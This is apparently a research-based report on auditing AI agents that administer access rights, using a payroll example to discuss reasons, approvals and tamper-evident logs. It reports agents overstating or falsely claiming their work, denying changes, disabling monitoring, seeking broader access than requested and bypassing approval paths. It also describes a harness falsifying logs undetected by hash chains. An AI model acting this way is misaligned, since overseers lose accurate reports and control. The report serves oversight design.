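Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much the reports leave out in 5,851 sessions where developers used coding agents on their own projects. They split each final report into single claims, matched every claim to at most one tool call, and counted the calls that no claim referred to. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. Much of the omission is due to brevity. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, so a typical report couldn't have covered more than about 7% under this method. Access-helper's three API calls would fit easily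 into two sentences, so the low percentage for coding sessions is weak evidence of how much a report on an access change would omit.

Their second result is more relevant to the reasons agents give. In 2,327 sessions, they could compare the report with both the agent's stated plan and the log. When an agent had followed its plan, the report tended to match the log at least as well as it matched the plan. The further the agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled that plan (a rank correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). For example, access-helper might plan to give Osei a read-only role, hit an error and make him an administrator instead. An auditor would particularly want an accurate account of that change, but if the pattern carries over, she is less likely to get one. The comparison used only the order of six broad types of action, so a report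 that resembled the plan didn't necessarily contain a false statement.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examined false statements by agents about their own work. Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models five tasks that required reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted into each model's context window. The test was lenient, because a file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line that occurred only in that file. Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of these incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim of a complete review and 27.5% with no mention of the gap. Smyth and colleagues count both as misleading, for a total of 80.4%. By model, the total ranged from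 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The false claims also concealed missed problems. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had seen every file. Requiring agents to pass work to subagents improved coverage, but for every model tested this way, at least 83% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the rates to other kinds of work.

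*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary work instead of a test. It compares each claim in 435 reports with the preceding records. The reports come from the same collection of developer sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used. One author labelled the claims and another verified the labels. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57. Often the agent had done real work but overstated its result. In one session, an agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the changes to the wrong place and reported "Done".

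Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user objected. Only 25 were unsupported explanations of a cause, the category closest to a false reason. In one, a helper agent suggested that an audio component might not be receiving sound, and the final report presented this as an established cause. The small number isn't very reassuring, because the classification includes only errors that a user noticed, and a user can notice a failed test much more easily than a wrong explanation.

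To test whether models disclose what influenced their answers, some researchers slip a hint into a question and check whether a model that uses the hint mentions it in its written reasoning. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which models mentioned the hint in fewer than 20% of cases. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that agents' explanations for using a tool may be plausible justifications produced after the fact, with no influence on the outcome.

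*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) distinguishes whether an agent carries out the decision it states from whether that decision follows from its stated reasoning. Its experiments used poker, where the odds provide a reference for a reasonable move, and found the weakness in the step from reasoning to decision. If access-helper behaved similarly, the log would correctly show that it had decided to use Payroll-Admins and had done so, but the explanation given for that choice might not support it.

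Most of this evidence comes from coding agents, and none of it from agents that administer accounts. Yang and colleagues note that their findings have not been tested in companies with different access controls and release processes. An agent that changes one group membership has less to summarise, and the directory's reply gives a clear result, so its account of what it did is probably more accurate than a report on a long coding session. The same can't be assumed of its account of why it made the change. False denials do happen in practice. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had denied a change it had made, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

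### Checking reasons against actions

Vispute and Kadam accept much of this objection. They acknowledge that the reasoning fields in the Agent Execution Record contain the agent's own account of its reasoning, which may be a rationalisation or plausible text with no content. They also note that models explain themselves in different styles, and that asking for reasons may produce more words without more insight. But they argue that self-reported reasons are more useful than none, that doctors and judges also write their own notes and opinions, and that a company can test the reasons against what the agent did.

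The first reply assumes that readers are suspicious of the reasons. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to check agents' work, several accepted a wrong answer because the process had seemed reasonable. A convincing false reason could similarly discourage an auditor from opening the ticket, leaving her worse off than an empty field would. The comparison with doctors is also weaker than it looks, because a doctor questioned about her notes may remember things she didn't write down. If a company asks access-helper to explain further, the model will generate a new text, possibly from the same log.

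Vispute and Kadam propose keeping a separate record of the agent's actions that the agent can read but not modify. A wrapper around each tool server copies every request and response, a second program logs shell commands before they run, and a third watches for changes to files. After each session, a script compares these logs with the agent's own record and calculates a fidelity score between 0 and 1 that accounts for hidden and invented calls. In their own deployment, this kind of comparison exposed errors such as an agent reporting a search in the Montreal region when its tool call specified Ashburn.

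The comparison can also partly test a stated intent. If an agent claims it wanted to rule out a network fault, an auditor can see whether it ran any network checks. But many false reasons also fit the action. "Osei needs to edit bank details" is consistent with adding him to Payroll-Admins, whether Ruiz asked for that or the model made it up. Vispute and Kadam concede that their method doesn't establish whether the reasoning is faithful. They plan to have experts rate the stated intent in 50 randomly chosen steps but have not yet reported results.

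Agents' reasons are therefore most useful when they refer to things that somebody else recorded. An auditor can check "Ruiz asked for edit access in HR-2291, and Payroll-Readers cannot edit bank details" against the ticket and the group's permissions, but "I chose the appropriate level of access" gives her nothing to look up. A company can ask for such references in the agent's instructions and reject reasons that don't identify a record.

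Software can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the earlier records. It found 87% of the claims that human annotators had labelled unfaithful, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model found 60% when given only a simple request to look for unfaithful claims. FaithDetector did far better than the older model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, which was much too lenient. But it can check claims only against the records it receives. If those don't include the ticket, it can't tell an invented purpose from one that Ruiz wrote.

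### Microsoft's Access Review Agent

Another approach is to have the language model write only the explanation and take no part in the decision. Microsoft tried this with the Access Review Agent, a preview feature of its Entra products. In an access review, a manager or group owner decides who on a list of people should keep their access. The agent gathered information about each person, recommended whether to approve or deny continued access, and discussed the recommendation with the reviewer in Microsoft Teams. The reviewer made the final decision, which the system submitted under the reviewer's identity.

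A deterministic score produced the recommendation, so the same inputs always gave the same result. The inputs included whether the person had signed in, whether their account was enabled, whether their employment had ended, and how closely they were connected with others who had the same access. The agent also considered recent job moves, decisions in earlier reviews and, for some types of access, the history of requests and approvals. A language model then turned these signals into a short justification.

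Microsoft removed the preview on 27 March 2026, citing customer feedback. It didn't explain what customers had objected to, so the withdrawal is not evidence against the scoring method. Microsoft said it would apply what it had learned to its ordinary access reviews.

The design has a clear advantage over asking a model why it did something, because the recommendation has a basis outside the model's text. A badly worded justification could mislead the reviewer, but it couldn't change the score. A company that stored the signals and the scoring rule could recalculate the recommendation, and an auditor could compare the result with the explanation.

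Nothing in the design guarantees that the explanation matches the score, though. Suppose the agent had reviewed Osei's membership and recommended removing him, mainly because he had little connection with the other members of Payroll-Admins. The model might have written:

> Kofi Osei rarely works with the payroll team and no longer needs this access.

The first half roughly describes a signal, although a weak connection in the directory doesn't prove that people rarely work together. The second half is a conclusion about his work that the score didn't contain. The model might also have mentioned three signals and left out the one that decided the result. A fixed template that listed each signal with its value would have avoided both errors.

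The score could also have been consistently wrong, because most of the signals had nothing to do with what the access was for. A contractor who signs in every day and knows the payroll team well might still have more access than he needs. Microsoft also warned that the agent's recommendations could differ from those in its ordinary review screen, so a log would have to identify which recommendation the reviewer saw.

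Finally, the justification explained the recommendation, not the reviewer's decision. A manager might have denied Osei access because the project had been cancelled, a fact none of the signals covered. If the log attached the model's text to her decision, an auditor would read a reason that wasn't hers. The log should label the text as the system's explanation and give the reviewer a separate field for her own reason, even if she often leaves it empty.

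### A reason field for the Payroll-Admins example

The field `"reason": "HR-2291"` in the payroll record could be replaced by four parts, each with its source. The ticket time, the policy and the wording are invented:

```
"reason": {
  "trigger": {
    "value": "HR-2291",
    "opened": "2026-10-12T08:47:00Z",
    "source": "ticket-system"
  },
  "purpose": {
    "value": "Correct 14 bank details that the bank rejected",
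    "source": "user:druiz",
    "copied_from": "HR-2291"
  },
  "permitted_by": {
    "value": "policy-27, version 4",
    "source": "company-directory"
  },
  "agent_account": {
    "value": "Payroll-Readers cannot edit bank details",
    "source": "agent:access-helper",
    "checked": false
  }
}
```

The harness copies the first two parts from the ticket system and the third from the directory's reply. The model writes only the last. A template can then turn the field into text, after the sentences about the operation and the actor:

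> **Trigger** (from the ticket system): HR-2291, opened on 12 October 2026 at 08:47 UTC.
> **Purpose** (written by Dana Ruiz in HR-2291): "Correct 14 bank details that the bank rejected."
> **Permitted by** (from the company directory): policy 27, version 4.
> **Agent's account** (written by access-helper, not checked): "Payroll-Readers cannot edit bank details."

If a part is missing, the template should print "none recorded". For the nightly removal of Ines Duarte, the trigger would be schedule 12 and the purpose would be whatever Ruiz entered when she created the schedule. The agent's account could stay empty, since the agent had little to decide.

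The labels show the auditor where to look. She can open HR-2291 to confirm the purpose, then compare it with the payroll system's own log. If Osei changed 14 bank details, his use of the access fits what Ruiz wrote. If he changed 60, the auditor has a reason to question both of them, which she would not have had from the ticket number alone.

The agent's account needs more care, even if it is true. Suppose the company also has a group called Payroll-Editors, whose members can edit bank details but cannot add other people. Payroll-Readers would have given Osei too little access, but Payroll-Editors would have given enough. An auditor who checked only the sentence in the log would mark it as correct. To find the better choice, she would have to look at the full list of payroll groups as it stood on 12 October.

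## The approver and what an approval covers

The payroll record shows Lena Park's account name, her role as owner of the payroll system, and the time of her approval, 09:02, but not what she approved. The entry would look the same whether she agreed to two days in Payroll-Admins for Kofi Osei or answered a message that read "payroll access for Kofi, ok?" The harness also wrote this field, so an auditor can't tell whether Park approved the change in a separate system or only typed "yes" to access-helper.

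### What counts as an approval

An approval is a decision to let a specific change, or a fixed list of changes, go ahead. A person with authority over the affected system must make that decision before the change happens. In logs, "approved" often has a looser meaning.

A request only shows that somebody wanted the change. Dana Ruiz wanted Osei to have access, and a careless reader could mistake her open ticket, HR-2291, for an approved one. A draft specification at the IETF for authorising agents' operations avoids this confusion by using separate tokens for the proposed operations and the confirmed authorisation.

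A confirmation is a click or reply that the agent's own interface records. Park may have meant it as an approval, but the only evidence comes from the software under audit. A grant is a permission that a separate authorization system issues and records. Many grants record a person's approval, but an agent can also obtain a grant for itself by proving its identity to the authorization server, so a grant number alone doesn't show that a person approved the action.

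A standing policy permits a class of changes in advance. Policy 27 lets contractors join Payroll-Admins under certain conditions, but its author had probably never heard of Osei. Some prompts combine an approval with a standing policy. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex let users choose between approving one action and giving broader permission for the session or longer. If Park chose the broader option when access-helper asked about Osei, and the agent then added two more contractors, she would have approved Osei's addition and created a small standing policy that covered the other two. The log has to record which option she chose.

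A review after a change can lead someone to reverse it, but only an earlier check can prevent it. When another model makes that check, the result isn't a decision by anyone responsible for payroll. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier examines each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. One session can therefore contain decisions by a model and by a person, and a log that marked both as "approved" would hide the difference. For a call the classifier allowed, an accurate entry would be "Automated check: passed", with the classifier's version.

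### The contents of an approver entry

An auditor needs to know who approved the change, what authority that person had, when the approval happened, which parameters the approver saw, and whether there were any conditions. For Osei's membership, the authorization server could record this grant, with some invented details:

```
{
  "grant": "g-7702",
  "approver": {"account": "user:lpark",
               "name": "Lena Park",
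               "signed_in_with": "passkey"},
  "authority": "payroll_system_owner since 2025-03-01",
  "approved_at": "2026-10-12T09:02:51Z",
  "shown_and_approved": {
    "operation": "group.member.add",
    "user": "kosei",
    "group": "payroll-admins",
    "expires": "2026-10-14T17:00:00Z"
  },
  "conditions": ["signed confidentiality agreement"],
  "withdrawn_at": null
}
```

An account name identifies Park only if nobody else can use the account. An agent that works through her browser could click "Approve" itself. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends sign-in methods that resist phishing, such as passkeys. It also describes a protocol that can send the request to the approver's phone, so the agent never handles her credentials.

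The entry must show the authority Park had on the day of the change, as with an agent's sponsor, because someone else may own the payroll system later. The approval must also still be valid when the change happens. If Park approved the change at 09:02 but withdrew the approval at 09:10, an entry that showed only the 09:02 approval would make the change at 09:14 look proper.

A condition is useful only if somebody can check it. "Fine, if his paperwork is done" leaves the auditor guessing which papers Park meant. "Signed confidentiality agreement" refers to a document that either existed at 09:14 or didn't. The plain-language entry should include that document:

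> At 09:02 UTC, Lena Park (lpark), the payroll system owner, approved adding Kofi Osei (kosei) to Payroll-Admins until 17:00 UTC on 14 October 2026 (grant g-7702, from the authorization server). The approval required a signed confidentiality agreement. Document 318, signed on 9 October 2026, met this condition.

### A grant and a click in the email case

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework of Nian and colleagues from single actions to claims such as "a person approves every external email". It tests that claim on a constructed case in which a firm's agent can read one folder of documents, summarise it and send emails. The firm's policy P-7 requires every external email with an attachment to be covered by a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the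 grant before the agent sends the email, and grants the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count.

In Zhao and colleagues' State B, the agent sends email tx-19 and its log refers to grant g-5531. The authorization server's log shows that user alvarez approved this grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and the same hash. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, recorded the delivery at 10:02:15 and calculated a matching hash. Three records, each with a different writer, show that the email complied with P-7.

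In State C, the agent sends email tx-23 with an attachment to a press address. Its log contains a confirmation from the chat interface under alvarez's account, but no grant. The gateway records the delivery. The authorization server's log is complete for the relevant period and contains no grant that covers the email, so tx-23 violates P-7. This one violation makes the firm's claim about the whole month false, even if every other email complied.

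The finding covers only whether P-7's requirement was met. Alvarez may have clicked, read the email carefully and wanted the agent to send it, but the click still didn't meet that requirement. The finding also depends on the server's log being complete, because if the log has gaps, a grant may have been made but not recorded.

### Why a confirmation cannot support the claim

Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each action together with the parameters that determine its effect. Zhao and colleagues prove in Corollary 2 that if the independent records don't show such an approval for some action, no sound method of judging those records can conclude that all the actions complied. Independent records are those written by systems outside the control of the agent and the team that runs it. A sound method never declares a false claim supported or a true claim contradicted.

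The proof compares two histories. In one, Park clicked "yes" in access-helper's chat window. In the other, she was at lunch, and a fault in the harness wrote the confirmation. The harness's log is the same in both, and so are the records of the directory and the authorization server, which had no part in the click. A method that reads only these records must give both histories the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong for the second, so a sound method can't return it for either.

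The same argument works for a missing parameter, such as an end date that the authorization server didn't record.

A verdict of "supported" has to be correct in every history that fits the records. This is stricter than practical auditing, where an auditor might reasonably believe a confirmation that Park remembers giving. Zhao and colleagues say that their verdicts are not professional audit opinions, and they leave aside sampling and materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter). They also assume that independent systems record accurately and that an approval under Park's signed-in account came from Park. The second assumption would be false if someone else gave the approval on Park's unlocked laptop.

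The corollary doesn't make a lone confirmation a violation. Email tx-23 was a violation because P-7 explicitly requires a grant. If the payroll rule requires only that the owner approve beforehand, a click that only the harness recorded leaves the case undecidable, since Park may have approved. The payroll record has this weakness too, because an auditor must trust the harness to have recorded Park's approval correctly to conclude that the company complied. A dated email from Park with all the parameters would help, but it's simpler to write the rule so that only a grant counts.

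### What the IETF draft requires

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues (short title AI-Auth) also holds that confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". An agent must not treat a click in its own interface as sufficient. It should turn the click into a request to the authorization server, which makes the final decision and issues the grant. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and published a new version in September 2026 as *AI Identity Management System* (AIMS). Zhao and colleagues quote the same sentence on confirmations from that version. The draft is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

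The draft is weaker on what a log must contain. Its minimum audit fields are:

- the agent's identifier
- the user or system that the agent acts for, if there is one
- the resource or tool
- the requested action and the authorization decision
- the time and an identifier that links related records
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later revocation or remedy, with its cause

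Zhao and colleagues point out that the list includes the action but not the parameters that determine its effect. The list also has no field for an approver. A log could therefore meet the minimum without showing who joined which group, for how long or with whose approval. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding the parameters to the standard itself.

The draft's protocol for asking a person starts when the agent's side requests approval, but an agent may not learn that it needs approval until a system refuses a call mid-task. Lombardo describes this practical gap in *Assembly Required*, along with a newer proposal to close it, the *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* by Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026).

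Under that proposal, the directory would respond to access-helper's attempt with a signed description of the operation: add kosei to payroll-admins until 17:00 UTC on 14 October. The agent must pass the description on unchanged. The authorization server checks the signature, determines who must approve, and gets Park's decision. It then issues a token that describes the approved operation, and the directory makes the change only if the token matches.

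Any summary that access-helper adds for Park is advisory. What she sees must come from the signed description or the directory itself, so the agent can't ask her to approve "payroll access for Kofi" and then make him an administrator. An early draft by Rosomakho and colleagues, which expires on 27 December 2026, lists changes to access policy and grants of administrative access among its examples.

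### Forty-eight hours approved, thirty days granted

Suppose Park approves a 48-hour membership in Payroll-Admins for Osei, and access-helper sets it to last 30 days. If the grant includes the duration, software can compare it with the directory's log and report a violation without knowing why the agent did it. Without the duration, software can't determine whether the agent exceeded the approval. If the log records only "lpark" and a time for the approval, a template will falsely state that Park approved the 30-day membership.

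A faithful entry would include both values:

> 12 October 2026, 09:14 UTC: The agent access-helper added the contractor Kofi Osei (kosei) to the group Payroll-Admins until 11 November 2026, 09:14 UTC. Lena Park (lpark) had approved membership for 48 hours, so the end date is later than she approved.

Agents sometimes try to use more access than people asked for. In an incident Anthropic describes, someone at the company asked Claude to provide read-only billing access, and Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. The auto mode classifier caught the mismatch.

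Durations cause problems even when the agent behaves well. The original record sets the end of Osei's membership at 17:00 on 14 October, almost 56 hours after the change. Ruiz and Park might both call that two days, but it is nearly eight hours longer. It's better for Park to see and approve an end time than a duration.

A membership that ended a day early would presumably be fine, because an approved end time is normally a maximum. A change of group is harder to judge. If access-helper put Osei in Payroll-Editors, which has fewer permissions, Park might be pleased, but she approved a different group. Software would need a record of both groups' permissions to recognise the change as a reduction. The policy should therefore specify which approved values are upper limits and which must match exactly.

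### Difficult approvals

Suppose Park asks access-helper to add her own assistant to Payroll-Admins and then approves the request. She has the authority, but nobody else has looked at the change. Separation of duties is the principle that one person shouldn't control every step of a sensitive task. For example, the person who approves a payment shouldn't also make it. Park broke a rule only if the policy requires a second person. P-7 doesn't require one, so in State B the email complies even though alvarez is both the user the agent acts for and the approver.

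An ordinary grant of delegated authority often has this form, so a grant from Ruiz to access-helper does not replace Park's approval. To check for separation of duties, software has to compare the principal, the approver and the person who receives access. It must compare people rather than accounts, because otherwise Ruiz could request access as druiz and approve the request as druiz-admin.

It can be harder to notice that an approver lacked authority. If Priya Nair, who maintains access-helper, approved Osei's membership at 09:02, the entry would contain a real person, a real time and the right parameters. Only a dated list of system owners would show that the decision wasn't hers to make. Chu found that agents' summaries can treat such an approval as valid. Rosomakho and colleagues propose that the authorization server choose the approver, which would prevent the agent from accepting the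 first "yes" in a chat channel. If Nair was standing in for Park that week, the company needs a record of that too.

Park can also approve a batch, for example 14 contractors with their groups and end dates on one list. The auditor checks each addition against the list, so a fifteenth contractor is not covered. Similarly, under P-7 one grant may cover several documents for one recipient. "Everyone on the autumn project" is not a batch, because people may join the project after Park approves. Some agents ask for approval of a plan instead of each step, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes. A plan that reads "set up payroll access for the autumn contractors" lets the agent choose the groups and dates, so nobody can later check those choices against the approval.

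Emergencies call for a rule made in advance. Suppose the payroll run fails at 02:40 on Sunday 18 October, while Park is asleep, and access-helper gives the on-call engineer, Mara Lind, administrator access. Park accepts the change at 08:30. If the policy requires prior approval without exceptions, the company has broken it. If a standing emergency rule lets on-call engineers in for four hours and requires the owner to review the change within a day, the company has complied. The entry must not present the review as an approval:

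> 18 October 2026, 02:40 UTC: The agent access-helper added the engineer Mara Lind (mlind) to the group Payroll-Admins until 06:40 UTC. No prior approval is recorded. Emergency rule 4 permitted the change. Lena Park (lpark) reviewed and accepted it at 08:30 UTC.

The most serious case may leave no trace in the request system. Suppose the company expects access-helper to file a request, which the system sends to Park for approval. But the agent's account also has permission to edit groups, so it adds Osei directly, without filing a request. An auditor who starts with the approvals will find that Park approved every request on file, and she'll miss Osei's addition. To find it, she has to start with the directory's list of changes and look for the approval behind each one.

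An agent can do this without bad intentions. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for other paths when someone denies them permission. The remedy is to have the directory refuse any sensitive change that arrives without a matching grant. Zhao and colleagues recommend the same for the mail gateway.

### Approval fatigue and scoped batches

An approver who clicks "yes" to everything adds little protection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic later published figures from its product and from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In the experiment, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

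*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which agents attempted actions beyond their task. The table shows how often people approved.

| Source | Content of the prompt | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, product data | Permission for a single action | 97% |
| Anthropic, product data | A plan | 61% |
| Anthropic, experiment | A clearly dangerous command | 86.4% |
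| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | An overreaching action, in the group that approved actions one by one | 40.3% |

The 97% is weak evidence of carelessness, because most prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands. The experiment with dangerous commands is better evidence, because testers stopped about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and Park might be more careful with her own payroll system. But that wouldn't explain why testers got worse as their sessions went on.

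Poor prompts contribute to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, which some users prefer to answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Park would face the same difficulty if access-helper asked her to approve "run sync_groups.py".

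One plausible remedy is to approve actions in scoped batches. Park would make one decision about 14 named contractors instead of 14 separate ones between meetings. Zhao and colleagues argue that approving every action may encourage people to trust the system too readily, while a grant for a scoped batch can still be checked. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of plans but 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that they engage more with larger decisions. This evidence is indirect, since users may reject a plan because they want different code, not because they've noticed a danger.

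But asking people to make fewer decisions doesn't always lead to better ones. In an analysis of 94 participants in the experiment on overreach, permission policies that people wrote themselves blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did. Only 16 participants were in the policy group, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points. The permission rules people write in practice also tend to be broad. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands, and many of these rules allowed practically anything, such as running any Python code.

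This evidence counts against standing policies more than against batches. A batch has a fixed list of changes, with a target and an end date for each, and the approver can read all of it. That advantage disappears if the list is too long. Park can read 14 lines, but if 400 accounts need access, she's unlikely to notice the three that belong to people who have left. The approval screen should put unusual cases first, and the company can plant errors to test her, just as it can to test its auditors.

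A company could use an automated classifier to filter out bad requests before they reach Park and still require her approval for the rest. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. It let through only 6 that the testers blocked. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

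### What the approver understood

A grant can show that Park's account approved certain parameters at 09:02 after a passkey sign-in, but not what Park understood. She may have thought that members of Payroll-Admins could only view payslips, or confused Kofi Osei with another contractor. Zhao and colleagues state this limit for both grants and confirmations. The IETF draft on agents' operations goes too far when it describes its authorization token as cryptographically verifying the user's intent, because a signature can verify only which text an account approved.

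This limit matters under the EU AI Act because Article 14 requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand a system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Zhao and colleagues point out that a log of confirmations is not evidence of that understanding or awareness. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Whether access-helper counts as high-risk would depend on its use.

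A company can still keep a copy of the screen Park saw and record how long she spent on it. If the screen explained that members could change bank details and add other administrators, she had the chance to learn what the group was for. If she approved 14 requests in 20 seconds, she can't have read them properly. An auditor can also ask her what she thought she was approving, but her answer may come months later, from someone the company may blame for the change.

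## Whether the record is complete and unaltered

An auditor who checks Lena Park's approval against the payroll record assumes that nobody has edited the record, that the log contains every change, and that each entry was correct when the harness wrote it. A log can meet any one of these conditions and fail the others.

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since they were written, and it is complete if it contains every relevant action. An entry is true if it matches what happened. If somebody changes the end date of Kofi Osei's membership in the log from 14 October to 14 November, the log loses its integrity. If the harness never wrote the entry, the log is incomplete, even if everything in it is intact and true. If the harness wrongly wrote that Osei had joined Payroll-Readers, the entry is false even if nobody has altered it since.

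### Append-only storage, hash chains and signatures

Append-only storage accepts new entries but does not allow old ones to be changed or deleted. The options in NIST's catalogue, reproduced by Open Security Architecture, include write-once media and log storage on a physically separate system from the one being audited. The protection depends on who runs the storage, because an administrator who can replace the whole store can replace the log.

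A hash chain doesn't prevent changes but makes them visible. Every entry contains the hash, or fingerprint, of the entry before it. Here are three of access-helper's entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Row | Entry | Previous hash | Hash of this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 October, 09:14: added kosei to payroll-admins until 14 October, 17:00 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 15 October, 02:00: removed iduarte from payroll-users | 7c1e | b409 |
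| 3 | 18 October, 02:40: added mlind to payroll-admins until 06:40 | b409 | 2fd8 |

The logging software hashes row 1, including the starting value 0000, and gets 7c1e. It copies 7c1e into row 2, hashes that row and gets b409, which it copies into row 3. An auditor's software can repeat the calculation and compare the results.

If someone changes the end date in row 1, the row's hash changes, perhaps to 91aa, but row 2 still contains 7c1e, so the check fails. If someone deletes row 2, row 3 contains a hash that no remaining row produces. But deleting row 3 leaves a valid chain of two rows. And anyone who can rewrite the file can edit row 1 and recalculate all the hashes, since the method isn't secret.

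A signature makes the second trick harder. The log's writer signs the latest hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key can recalculate the hashes but can't sign the result. The key's owner can still do both. An old signature also remains valid if later rows are deleted. If the writer signed b409 on 15 October, that signature still matches a log that ends at row 2.

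A checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest hash held by another party, remedies both problems. If the company's outside auditor received 2fd8 on 18 October, nobody can later change or drop any of the three rows without causing a mismatch. Newer rows are unprotected until the next checkpoint.

| What happened | Hash chain | Signed chain | Signed chain with an outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
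| An intruder edited row 1 but not the hashes | detected | detected | detected |
| An intruder edited row 1 and recalculated the hashes | missed | detected | detected |
| Someone cut off row 3 and kept an older signature | missed | missed | detected |
| The key's owner edited row 1 and signed the new chain | missed | missed | detected |
| The harness wrote a false row | missed | missed | missed |
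| The harness never wrote a row | missed | missed | missed |

CloudTrail, the log of API calls in Amazon's cloud, hashes every log file it delivers and signs an hourly digest file that lists the hashes, according to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*. Each digest also contains the signature of the previous one, as AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains, so the digests form a chain. A customer can use them to detect a changed or deleted log file, or to confirm that no log files were delivered in a given period. The digests cover only what CloudTrail delivered, so they can't reveal an action that it never logged.

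For large logs, engineers often use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs so that a short proof can show that an entry belongs to the log. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a program Zhang built to record agents' actions this way. A proof for one entry among 10,000 takes only 448 bytes. The tree alone can't ensure that every action is recorded, so the design aims for completeness by requiring an agent's gated actions to pass through the program. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the machine could stop the program, edit its storage and rebuild the tree.

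The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to fix. Suppose access-helper also added a contractor to Payroll-Admins on 16 October and the harness wrote nothing. The log's three rows, their hashes, the signature and the checkpoint would be the same as if the addition had never happened. Numbering the rows wouldn't help, because the harness assigns a number only when it writes a row. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for agents and explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

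Numbering log entries helps reveal missing ones if something other than the harness assigns the numbers. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate witnesses at five points that an agent has to pass through to act, such as tool calls and messages to other agents. Each witness numbers what it observes, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the sequence. This works only for channels that have a witness, so an agent with another route to the directory could still act unseen.

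### The Hearsay study

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) tests how much an auditor can learn from a log that only the harness wrote. The title comes from the courtroom rule that a party's own statement about its conduct doesn't prove what it did.

An audit covered the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, mostly for coding agents. In all sixteen, only the harness wrote the record. Three kept an append-only log, and the other thirteen didn't. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. Neither model found a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. No person checked this finding, and the audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

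Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to the log of one harness, aider, and made the harness falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it omitted the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

A careful reader might still notice that something is wrong. To test this, one study had five harnesses run fourteen coding tasks twice each with Claude Sonnet 5, with a limit of seven minutes per run. This gave 140 runs, and the study later added 140 with DeepSeek V4 and 84 with GPT-5.5. Copies of 115 records from the first set each contained one change: an omission, a rewrite or a fabrication. The changes were deliberately subtle, and a strong model that saw the original and the altered copy side by side picked out the altered one no more often than chance. Each reader then judged single records without seeing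 the other version.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panels, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

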